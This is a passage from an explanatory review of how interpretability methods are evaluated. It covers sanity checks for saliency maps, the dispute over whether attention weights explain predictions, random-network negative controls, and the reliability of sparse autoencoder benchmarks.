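where x is the image and S is the score. A pixel has a large gradient if changing its brightness slightly would change the score a lot. For a toy model with two pixels and the score 3x₁ − 2x₂, the map is (3, −2), so brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it.

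Gradient maps of real networks look speckled, and researchers have invented many alternatives:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient as the image fades in from a baseline, usually a black picture, then multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline.
- Guided backpropagation throws away negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, which gives a cleaner picture.
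- Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the guided backpropagation one.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.

People often chose between these methods by how the maps looked. If a network labels a photo "bird", a map that outlines the bird seems right, but an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines the bird without using the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the two in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector. Someone who expects the network to rely on the bird could accept either picture as an explanation.

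### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a negative control. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made a new map of the same image. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. They randomised the layers cumulatively from the output towards the input, and also tried randomising one layer at a time. The table shows the cumulative results.

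| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | No change, even with every layer random | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change, even with every layer random | Fail |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Positive and negative values are scrambled, but the object stays visible | Mixed |

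They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

To see how a random network could produce an outline, Adebayo and colleagues analysed the gradient of a network with one convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the neighbouring filter positions are active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a plain patch of sky, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at the edge of a bird. Edges therefore show up even if the filter is random.

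### Objections to the randomisation test

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who helped invent integrated gradients, objected to an earlier version of this work. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations, as measured by rank correlation. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. It ignored whether each value was positive or negative, and it included black pixels. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a value of zero, and nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image is black. Two otherwise unrelated maps that share that many zeros have a rank correlation of about 0.98.

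When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it settled at about 0.4, the same value they got by multiplying the image by random numbers. This was a good correction, and the later paper reported results with and without signs. But it also showed that part of an unsigned map comes from the image itself, so a viewer could still mistake the image's structure for something the network had learned.

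Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result depends on the task. A handwritten-digit image contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network may respond to it, and then the trained and random maps should look alike, whatever the method. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the one from the first group. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, now passed.

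This shows that guided backpropagation is not just an edge detector. But most decisions people want to explain involve photos more like the 2018 images than the espresso and baboon, and on those photos a convincing map is still poor evidence that the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised how the test compares maps and the order in which it randomises layers. A method does well if its maps before and after randomisation are dissimilar. A method that produced only random noise would therefore do very well, because two samples of noise don't resemble each other. Binder and colleagues proved that noise alone lowers the similarity score, so the test favours gradient maps, which are noisy.

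Starting with the layers nearest the output also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Suppose a neuron in a randomised layer receives two equal-sized groups of signals, one five times as strong as the other. When the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 6% of the time. The parts of the image that produced strong signals therefore usually still matter most, and an accurate map should highlight them. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely alter the output, in which case an accurate map should barely change either.

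Binder and colleagues accepted that a saliency map should depend on the network's weights. They recommended using the randomisation test only to check whether randomising the weights has any effect on the map, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to fix the test. One of their versions averages out noise, and another measures how much more complex the map becomes once the whole network is randomised.

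Researchers still use the original test, though some now give it less weight. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as "a complementary diagnostic tool" and cites the criticisms. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of networks that identify crop diseases, used it on 40 images of apple plants. When the classifier and the last block of layers were randomised, the SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, against 0.37 for Grad-CAM. *FedXCrop* concluded that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that readers should be cautious about its better score for finding diseased spots. That caution is sensible, but the order of randomisation may explain much of the difference. Once every layer was random, the correlations were 0.26 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for Grad-CAM.

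### Removing the pixels that matter

Binder and colleagues also doubted the randomisation test because another test ranked the methods in the opposite order. They blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, as did layer-wise relevance propagation, a method several of them had helped invent. However, tests that remove parts of an image also have problems.

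Removal tests check a saliency map by deleting the pixels it marks as important, which should lower the classifier's accuracy more than deleting others. But the network may fail because a photo full of grey holes is unlike anything it saw in training, not because it has lost useful information. Hooker and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with a constant colour. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photos with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

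They therefore proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains new networks on the altered images. A better method should cause a larger drop in accuracy. On three large datasets, deleting the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. Those methods were also no better than an edge detector. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that measures how much the maps vary, did far better than random.

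Retraining makes the damaged images familiar, but it also changes the network being tested. Suppose the original network recognises foxes by their ears, and a map correctly highlights the ears. A network retrained on images without the ears may learn to recognise foxes by their tails and do just as well, so the map will look useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network differs from the original and that redundant information can hide a good map's effect.

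The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal an image's class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images from this pattern alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full images. When a saliency map fits an object closely, deleting the pixels it highlights leaves a hole in the shape of the object, which the retrained network can learn to recognize. This may be one reason several methods did worse than random deletion in the ROAR tests.

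The leak made the results depend on the order of removal. Removing the most important pixels first made one version of SmoothGrad the worst of four related methods, while removing the least important first made it the best. Across eight methods, the rankings from the two orders had a correlation of −0.01. Rong and colleagues then filled each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels and a little noise, which made the holes much harder to detect and raised the correlation to 0.61. Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so they dropped it and cut the computing time by about 99%. They called the new test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

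*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluates a new saliency method with ROAD and several measures of whether the map falls on the object in the photo. ROAD avoids much of the leak, but, as with Regnault's thermometers, agreement between removal orders doesn't show that either ranking is right. The object measures depend on the assumption that the network relied on the object rather than the background, which is much the same assumption people made when they judged maps by eye.

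Researchers can get closer to ground truth by planting a known cause for a network's decision. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks with a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes the network give a chosen answer. The benchmark replaces the pixels a map highlights with those from the clean version of the image, which leaves no gaps. This is a positive control, like Yona and Greenfeld's espresso task. A method that passes can find a planted cause, but it might still miss the subtler ones that networks learn from ordinary photos.

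### Attention weights

The other dispute was about whether attention weights explain the decisions of systems that process text. Many of these systems use a mechanism called attention, which gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the words' internal representations in those proportions. It is easy to read the word with the largest weight as the main reason for the decision.

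Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, gave two reasons not to treat attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions. The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. They could also find very different weights that led to the same prediction.

Suppose that, in a simplified film review, "dull" and "tedious" each have a value of −2 and every other word has a value of 0. If the attention weights are 0.8 on "dull" and 0.1 on "tedious", the total is −1.8. Swapping the two weights leaves the total and the classifier's prediction unchanged, but "tedious" now seems to be the main reason for the prediction instead of "dull".

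Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. In the film review, either set of weights could be a fair account of a classifier that used it. The existence of an alternative is damaging only if an explanation has to be the only one possible. They also argued that a proper test must consider the whole model, and proposed four:

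- Give every word the same weight. If the model does just as well, its learned weights can't explain much.
- Train the model several times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Freeze the weights from a trained model and use them in a simpler one, to see whether they carry useful information.
- Train a complete model to make the same predictions with different weights, instead of altering the weights alone.

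Wiegreffe and Pinter found alternative weights, but these performed badly in the test with frozen weights. The learned weights had therefore captured something about the task that the alternatives had not. This weakens Jain and Wallace's second argument, but it doesn't show that the largest weight always marks the most important word.

Their first argument had a different weakness, because it judged attention by comparing it with gradients. A low correlation between the two shows that at least one is a poor guide to importance, but not which one. Hooker and colleagues had already found that gradients did worse than random guesses at picking out important pixels. That result was for images and the test had flaws, but it was a reason not to treat gradients as ground truth.

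*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggested that anyone who wants to know which words mattered most could avoid the argument over attention by using saliency methods, which exist for that purpose. This is reasonable advice about which tool to try first, but the accuracy of saliency methods was also in dispute.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished two things that people had meant by a good explanation. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its answer. A program that learns to imitate human explanations may write very plausible ones, but they aren't guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg considered a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst kind, particularly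 where it has legal consequences. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), called the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

The distinction also describes what went wrong with saliency maps. People who judged the maps by eye were measuring plausibility, and an edge detector's picture of a bird is a plausible explanation of the label "bird" without being a faithful one.

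Researchers now often measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) had GPT-4o rate the plausibility of explanations written by language models and measured faithfulness by another method. Models that scored well on one tended to score well on the other, though the paper notes that its sample was small. Even a strong correlation across models would not show that a particular convincing explanation was faithful.

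A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person reading it. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention improved people's trust in the model and their reliance on it, using only tasks where attention agreed with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation. Jain and Wallace had reached a similar verdict, but they had tested faithfulness.

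The dispute over attention therefore mostly split into separate questions instead of being settled. The question of faithfulness has a partial answer. The largest weight does not necessarily mark the most important word, but the weights may still contain useful information about how a particular model works. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, described the wider debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon". Some researchers have since made that debate less important by treating attention as evidence to analyse instead of as a finished explanation. *Learning to Explain* (2026), for example, trains a separate system to work out each word's importance from the attention patterns.

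### Untrained networks as dead salmon

Researchers have applied Adebayo and colleagues' negative control to many methods besides saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the dead salmon whose brain scan appeared to show activity. The paper lists many kinds of interpretability method, including sparse autoencoders, that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

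One of its targets is the probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict something, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the network represents that property. They usually compare the probe's accuracy with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares it instead with the accuracy of the same kind of probe on B random versions of the network:

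p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained language model BERT easily beat guessing, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

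The other layers may still contain the information. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a word like "awful" leaves a trace that a probe can learn to detect. Comparing the trained network with a random one separates what the network has computed from what was already in the words. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The initial word representations in a small model, Pythia-160m, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered that figure to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers the trained network was clearly ahead, so training had added some knowledge of geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

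*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of correction "a low bar", because a method can beat random networks and still give several incompatible explanations that fit a trained network equally well. Jain and Wallace had found the same problem with attention. Testing more random networks won't solve it. Researchers can sometimes tell the explanations apart by intervening on different parts of the network. When they can't, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

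A random network is also a less certain negative control than a dead fish. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) examined methods that estimate how much each training example influences a model's predictions. One of them, TRAK, gave informative scores even when the network had random weights. In one test, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 10% of the examples, and TRAK's scores helped to find them. The researchers presented the use of random weights as an advantage, because it could avoid the need to train a network. Such scores can be useful for finding bad labels even if the network is untrained, but anyone who offers them as an account of what a network learned in training would first have to show that a trained network gives better ones.

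## Sparse autoencoders: scoring features without a known answer

People use saliency maps and attention weights to explain one decision at a time. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models because they wanted a general list of the concepts a network works with, so that anyone could look up which ones were active at a given moment. Nobody has a correct version of that list to compare an SAE with, so researchers score SAEs with proxy metrics. By 2026 they were arguing about the metrics as much as about the SAEs.

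### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model that most of these studies use, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret.

The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers, and does so by giving each concept a direction instead of a number of its own. An activation x is then a sum,

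x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is the direction of one feature and each a is the strength of that feature. There are far more features than numbers in x, so the directions must overlap, but this does little harm if nearly all the strengths are zero at any one time.

An SAE tries to recover the features from the activations alone. In the standard version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, an encoder E turns the activation into a longer list z, and a decoder D uses z to rebuild the activation:

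z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned constants. Each entry in z is called a latent, and each column of D is the direction the SAE has learned for one latent. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second part is λ times the sum of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero and makes z a sparse code. Training minimizes the loss without using labels for what any latent should mean.

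A low loss does not guarantee the right features. Suppose "law" has the direction (1, 0), "medicine" has (0, 1) and "malpractice" has (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (1.2, 1.6) can be reconstructed perfectly as 2 units of "malpractice", or as 1.2 units of "law" plus 1.6 of "medicine". The loss is lower for "malpractice" because its latents add up to 2 instead of 2.8. This would be true even if the network had really combined two separate concepts.

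Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time.

### The metrics in SAEBench

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in March 2025, collects eight metrics into one benchmark. They used it to score more than 200 SAEs. Four kinds of measurement matter most here:

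- Reconstruction measures how closely x̂ matches x, often as the share of the variation in x that the SAE reproduces (its explained variance).
- Automated interpretation has a language model describe a latent from texts that activate it, then checks whether the description predicts which other texts will.
- Sparse probing checks how well a simple classifier can detect a known concept, such as a person's profession, from just one or a few latents.
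- Causal editing changes some latents to alter one fact, so that the model places Paris in Japan, for example, but still expects Parisians to speak French.

Karvonen and colleagues warned against relying on reconstruction. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent, and its reconstructions would be perfect but explain nothing. Sparsity can also distort the features. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE that learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" rather than "pig" and "mammal" can represent a pig with one active latent instead of two. This effect, called feature absorption, can produce a latent that responds to 95% of words starting with S but not to the rest, for no obvious reason.

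### The 2025 comparisons

According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), two teams trained SAEs on small language models in 2023 and found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. Other researchers soon scaled the method up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two practical tasks. One was to detect whether a text contained a concept, and the other was to steer a model into writing about the concept while still following an unrelated instruction. The concepts came from the published labels of the SAEs' own latents.

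One of the simpler methods, difference-in-means, averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations steers it towards the concept. The table gives average results for two Gemma models. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model graded the steering from 0 to 2.

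| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, using the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, choosing the latent with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly to blame for the SAEs' results. The last two rows show the effect of choosing a better latent for each concept. This nearly closed the gap in detection, though it only brought the SAE level with counting words, and it didn't improve steering.

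*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) summarises two more disappointments that followed that year. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even in difficult conditions where SAEs might have helped, such as scarce data or wrong labels. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similar trouble with a safety-related detection task, and announced in the title of its report that it was "deprioritising" SAE research.

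Defenders replied that the tests had used SAEs badly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents by matching them to the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a check on steering ability. Steering with these latents brought the scores for several topics to about the level of LoRA in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

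This shows that some latents steer much better than AxBench suggested. But the comparison is not like for like, because AxBench tested how well an SAE handled given concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for concepts that their SAE handled well. The LoRA scores came from AxBench's original concepts, and the new ones were probably easier, because prompting also improved on them.

### Baselines with frozen parts

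Korznikov and colleagues used a negative control to test the metrics. Earlier weight-randomisation tests had scrambled the network that researchers wanted to explain. Korznikov and colleagues left the network alone and fixed part of the SAE at random values, then trained the rest as usual. They made three kinds of baseline:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random, and the SAE learns only its thresholds and its decoder.
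- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

Fully trained SAEs scored slightly higher than the best baselines on automated interpretation (0.90 against 0.87) and sparse probing (0.72 against 0.69), and slightly lower on causal editing (0.72 against 0.73). High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an SAE has learned the network's real features.

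Those figures use the best baseline separately for each metric. The table shows all three for a BatchTopK SAE with 160 active latents, averaged over three random seeds.

| Metric | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
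| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the fully trained SAE on every task. The soft-frozen decoder did well on editing but fell well behind on probing with five latents, and the frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two SAE designs and three model layers, the fully trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The word "match" in the paper's abstract is too strong. Still, many of the gaps are remarkably small given how much of each baseline was random.

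The baselines learned a great deal themselves, so the results also don't show that full training learns nothing. They trained on the same 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) as the full SAEs, and even the soft-frozen directions could still move considerably. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can be about thirty times as similar to a real feature as a random direction would typically be.

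Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent, but their calculation requires a similarity close to 1. Their better evidence is that when they tightened the limit to require a similarity of at least 0.95 to the starting point, which lets a latent lean by only 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

Chanin found a further problem with freezing the decoder by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder so that each latent got another latent's direction. This ruins the SAE as an account of the network, but its scores for sparse probing and automated interpretation did not change, because those metrics depend only on when a latent is active, not on its direction. A baseline with random directions and a trained encoder should therefore do fairly well on them.

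Chanin also tried an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted so that about the usual number of latents were active:

| Metric | Trained SAE | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The random SAE is a cleaner negative control than a partly trained baseline, and the trained SAE clearly beat it on every metric. But the random SAE's scores still look good on their own. Someone who compared its probing score of 0.74 with the 0.5 expected from guessing would think it had learned something.

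Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", a conclusion that fits both sets of results. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also report scores for the frozen baselines.

### Features with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the right number of total and active latents, then counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

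When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43%.

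These results are strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, but weaker evidence about how well SAEs work on real networks. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations can only be harder, because real features are correlated and the features in their artificial data were independent. But their artificial data had one active feature for every five dimensions, while their SAEs for Gemma had one active latent for every fourteen, so active features may have been more crowded in the artificial data. TopK's success does show that the artificial problem was solvable.

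TopK's success in the simple set-up counts against the claim that SAEs in general fail. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this success was an artefact of that set-up, because on real activations the frozen versions of TopK again scored nearly as well as the trained one. This argument fails because they had just shown that the metrics can't distinguish an SAE that has learned real features from one that hasn't. None of the study's metrics can establish whether TopK recovered Gemma's features.

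### Auditing the benchmark

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, tested its metrics more directly in a May 2026 paper.

One part of it measured noise. Chanin scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed that the evaluation used. If a metric's scores have a standard deviation of s across those runs, then two SAEs with one score each must differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before anyone can be 95% confident that the gap is more than evaluation noise. The 2.78 would be 1.96 if s were known exactly, and is larger because five runs give only a rough estimate of it. For sparse probing with one latent, s was 0.009, so the minimum reliable difference is about 0.035.

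This figure can be used to check a gap that Korznikov and colleagues reported. With 225 active latents, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.70 on single-latent probing and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, which they described as "a difference of only 0.05". Both scores come from a single seed, on the same metric and the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Chanin used. The gap is larger than 0.035, so evaluation noise probably doesn't explain it. The frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE.

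The check is limited because Chanin's threshold comes from a different SAE and leaves out variation between training runs. In Korznikov and colleagues' three-seed results, the fully trained SAE's probing score had a standard deviation of 0.026, almost three times Chanin's figure. With that much variation, a single gap of 0.05 would not be convincing. But with 160 active latents, the three-seed averages were 0.72 for the fully trained SAE and 0.64 for the frozen encoder, a statistically significant gap, so the frozen encoder does seem to be worse.

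No single threshold suits every number in the paper. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 would be reliable by Chanin's threshold for automated interpretation, 0.016, but Chanin sampled 1,000 latents and Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200. With 200 latents, the threshold would be about 0.03, roughly the size of the gap.

Chanin's most serious criticisms were of two metrics that test whether an SAE keeps concepts separate. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to use one trait to predict another, such as gender to predict profession, and checks whether deleting the latents for gender removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents for one category and checks whether only the classifier for that category gets worse.

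When Chanin deleted 500 latents, both SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. With the standard ten deletions, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. TPP was also very noisy. With 50 deletions, its average score was 0.094, and the smallest reliable difference between scores was 0.083.

A score that falls during training is suspicious, but it counts against a metric only if training improves the features. Training lowers the loss, but whether a lower loss means better features is part of the dispute, so Chanin also needed a test with known answers. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with 16,384 known features, some of which belong to hierarchies like "pig" and "mammal". The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the SAEs agreed with two measures of true quality, where 1 is perfect agreement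 and 0 is none. One measure is based on whether the latents point in the right directions, and the other on whether they are active at the right times.

| Metric | Right directions | Right times |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| SCR, 10 deletions | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 deletions | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 deletions | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 deletions | +0.60 | −0.49 |

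Sparse probing performed best. SCR looks acceptable with ten deletions, but it failed a positive control, ranking a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the known features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP with 500 deletions correlates positively with one measure of quality and negatively with the other. It also did at least as well on a negative control, a set of features the SAEs were too small to have learned, so its scores apparently reflected something other than learned features.

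Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues had cited SCR as one of the metrics that showed a clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs, so the case for them is now weaker. They still have support from other metrics, including causal editing and feature absorption.

The better metrics are unreliable for detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. Of 34 metrics, counting different settings separately, only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including the original version of single-latent probing, a different variant scored best for each seed. Researchers usually improve SAEs through small changes like these, so many of the improvements they report could be due to chance.

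One newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, was much steadier. Its minimum reliable difference for a single latent is 0.004. This suggests that the noise can be fixed, at least for probing.

### The circle in the synthetic data

In synthetic data, unlike in real networks, the true features are known, because the people who generate the data decide what a feature is. Both studies generated each activation as a sparse sum of fixed directions, which is how the superposition hypothesis describes activations in real networks. A metric that passes Chanin's test can identify good SAEs if real networks do work this way, but the test can't show whether they do.

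De Luc's mixtures of hot and cold water had the same weakness, because they relied on an assumption that nobody could check without a thermometer. Similarly, checking the superposition hypothesis would involve looking for sparse features in a real network, and the main tool for finding them is an SAE.

The results also depend on the details of the artificial data. When Chanin changed how often features appeared or how much their strengths varied, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Nobody knows which version is most like a real network. Researchers can't use artificial data to test automated interpretation or causal editing, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe and no facts to edit.

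Synthetic tests can rule out bad SAEs and bad metrics, but passing them doesn't show that an SAE or metric is good. If an SAE can't find the features when the hypothesis is true by construction, it has a problem whether or not the hypothesis holds for real networks. A metric that gives a perfect SAE a low score is flawed regardless, too. Regnault's comparability test ruled out bad thermometers in much the same way.

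Researchers have also tested whether separately trained SAEs find the same features, and agreement was poor. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to one trained on 500 million on reconstruction and sparse probing. Yet for one SAE design, only 2% of the smaller run's features closely matched those of the full run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Two SAEs can therefore get similar scores with almost entirely different features, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' complaint using SAEs with no frozen parts.

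SAEs may disagree less than these figures suggest. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and tend to fall within the same small regions of activation space each time. In the earlier example, one SAE might learn "law" and "medicine" while another learned "law" and "malpractice", dividing the same plane differently. We could then be more confident about the plane, but we still wouldn't know which concepts the network uses.

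### Usefulness as the judge

Some researchers have stopped asking whether the features are real and instead test whether SAEs are useful for practical tasks. AxBench and Google DeepMind's report both took this approach, which avoids much of the circularity. If prompting steers a model better than an SAE does, an engineer who wants to steer it should use prompts, whatever the truth about superposition. Researchers can judge an SAE by its results, as they could with the laser Collins studied.

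It is harder to tell whether steering has worked. AxBench uses a language model to grade the results, and Jørgensen and Hansen found several cases where it gave zero for including a concept even though the text plainly contained that concept or something close to it. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give higher marks than a language model did. When comparing methods, low marks overall matter less than whether the grader favours one method over another. The trial showed no clear sign of such favouritism, but it was too small to rule it out.

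Jørgensen and Hansen also think comparing steering with prompting is somewhat unfair, because developers train models to follow prompts. They describe steering with SAE latents as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for commercial use. They think it is useful in research, because if strengthening a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that is better evidence for the label than a list of texts that activate the latent. This is a fair point about what steering is for, but accepting it means giving up the claim that SAEs are a practical way to control models.

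The best objection to these practical tests is that they start with a concept chosen in advance. Difference-in-means needs examples of the concept, and a prompt needs its name. An SAE needs neither, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers originally hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, and a contest to detect or steer a given concept doesn't measure that. A fairer test would be to hide something unexpected in a model, as in the backdoor benchmark for saliency maps, and see which method helps people find it. Even if SAEs proved useful there, that wouldn't show that their features were real, since a rough or even false description of a network can be useful.

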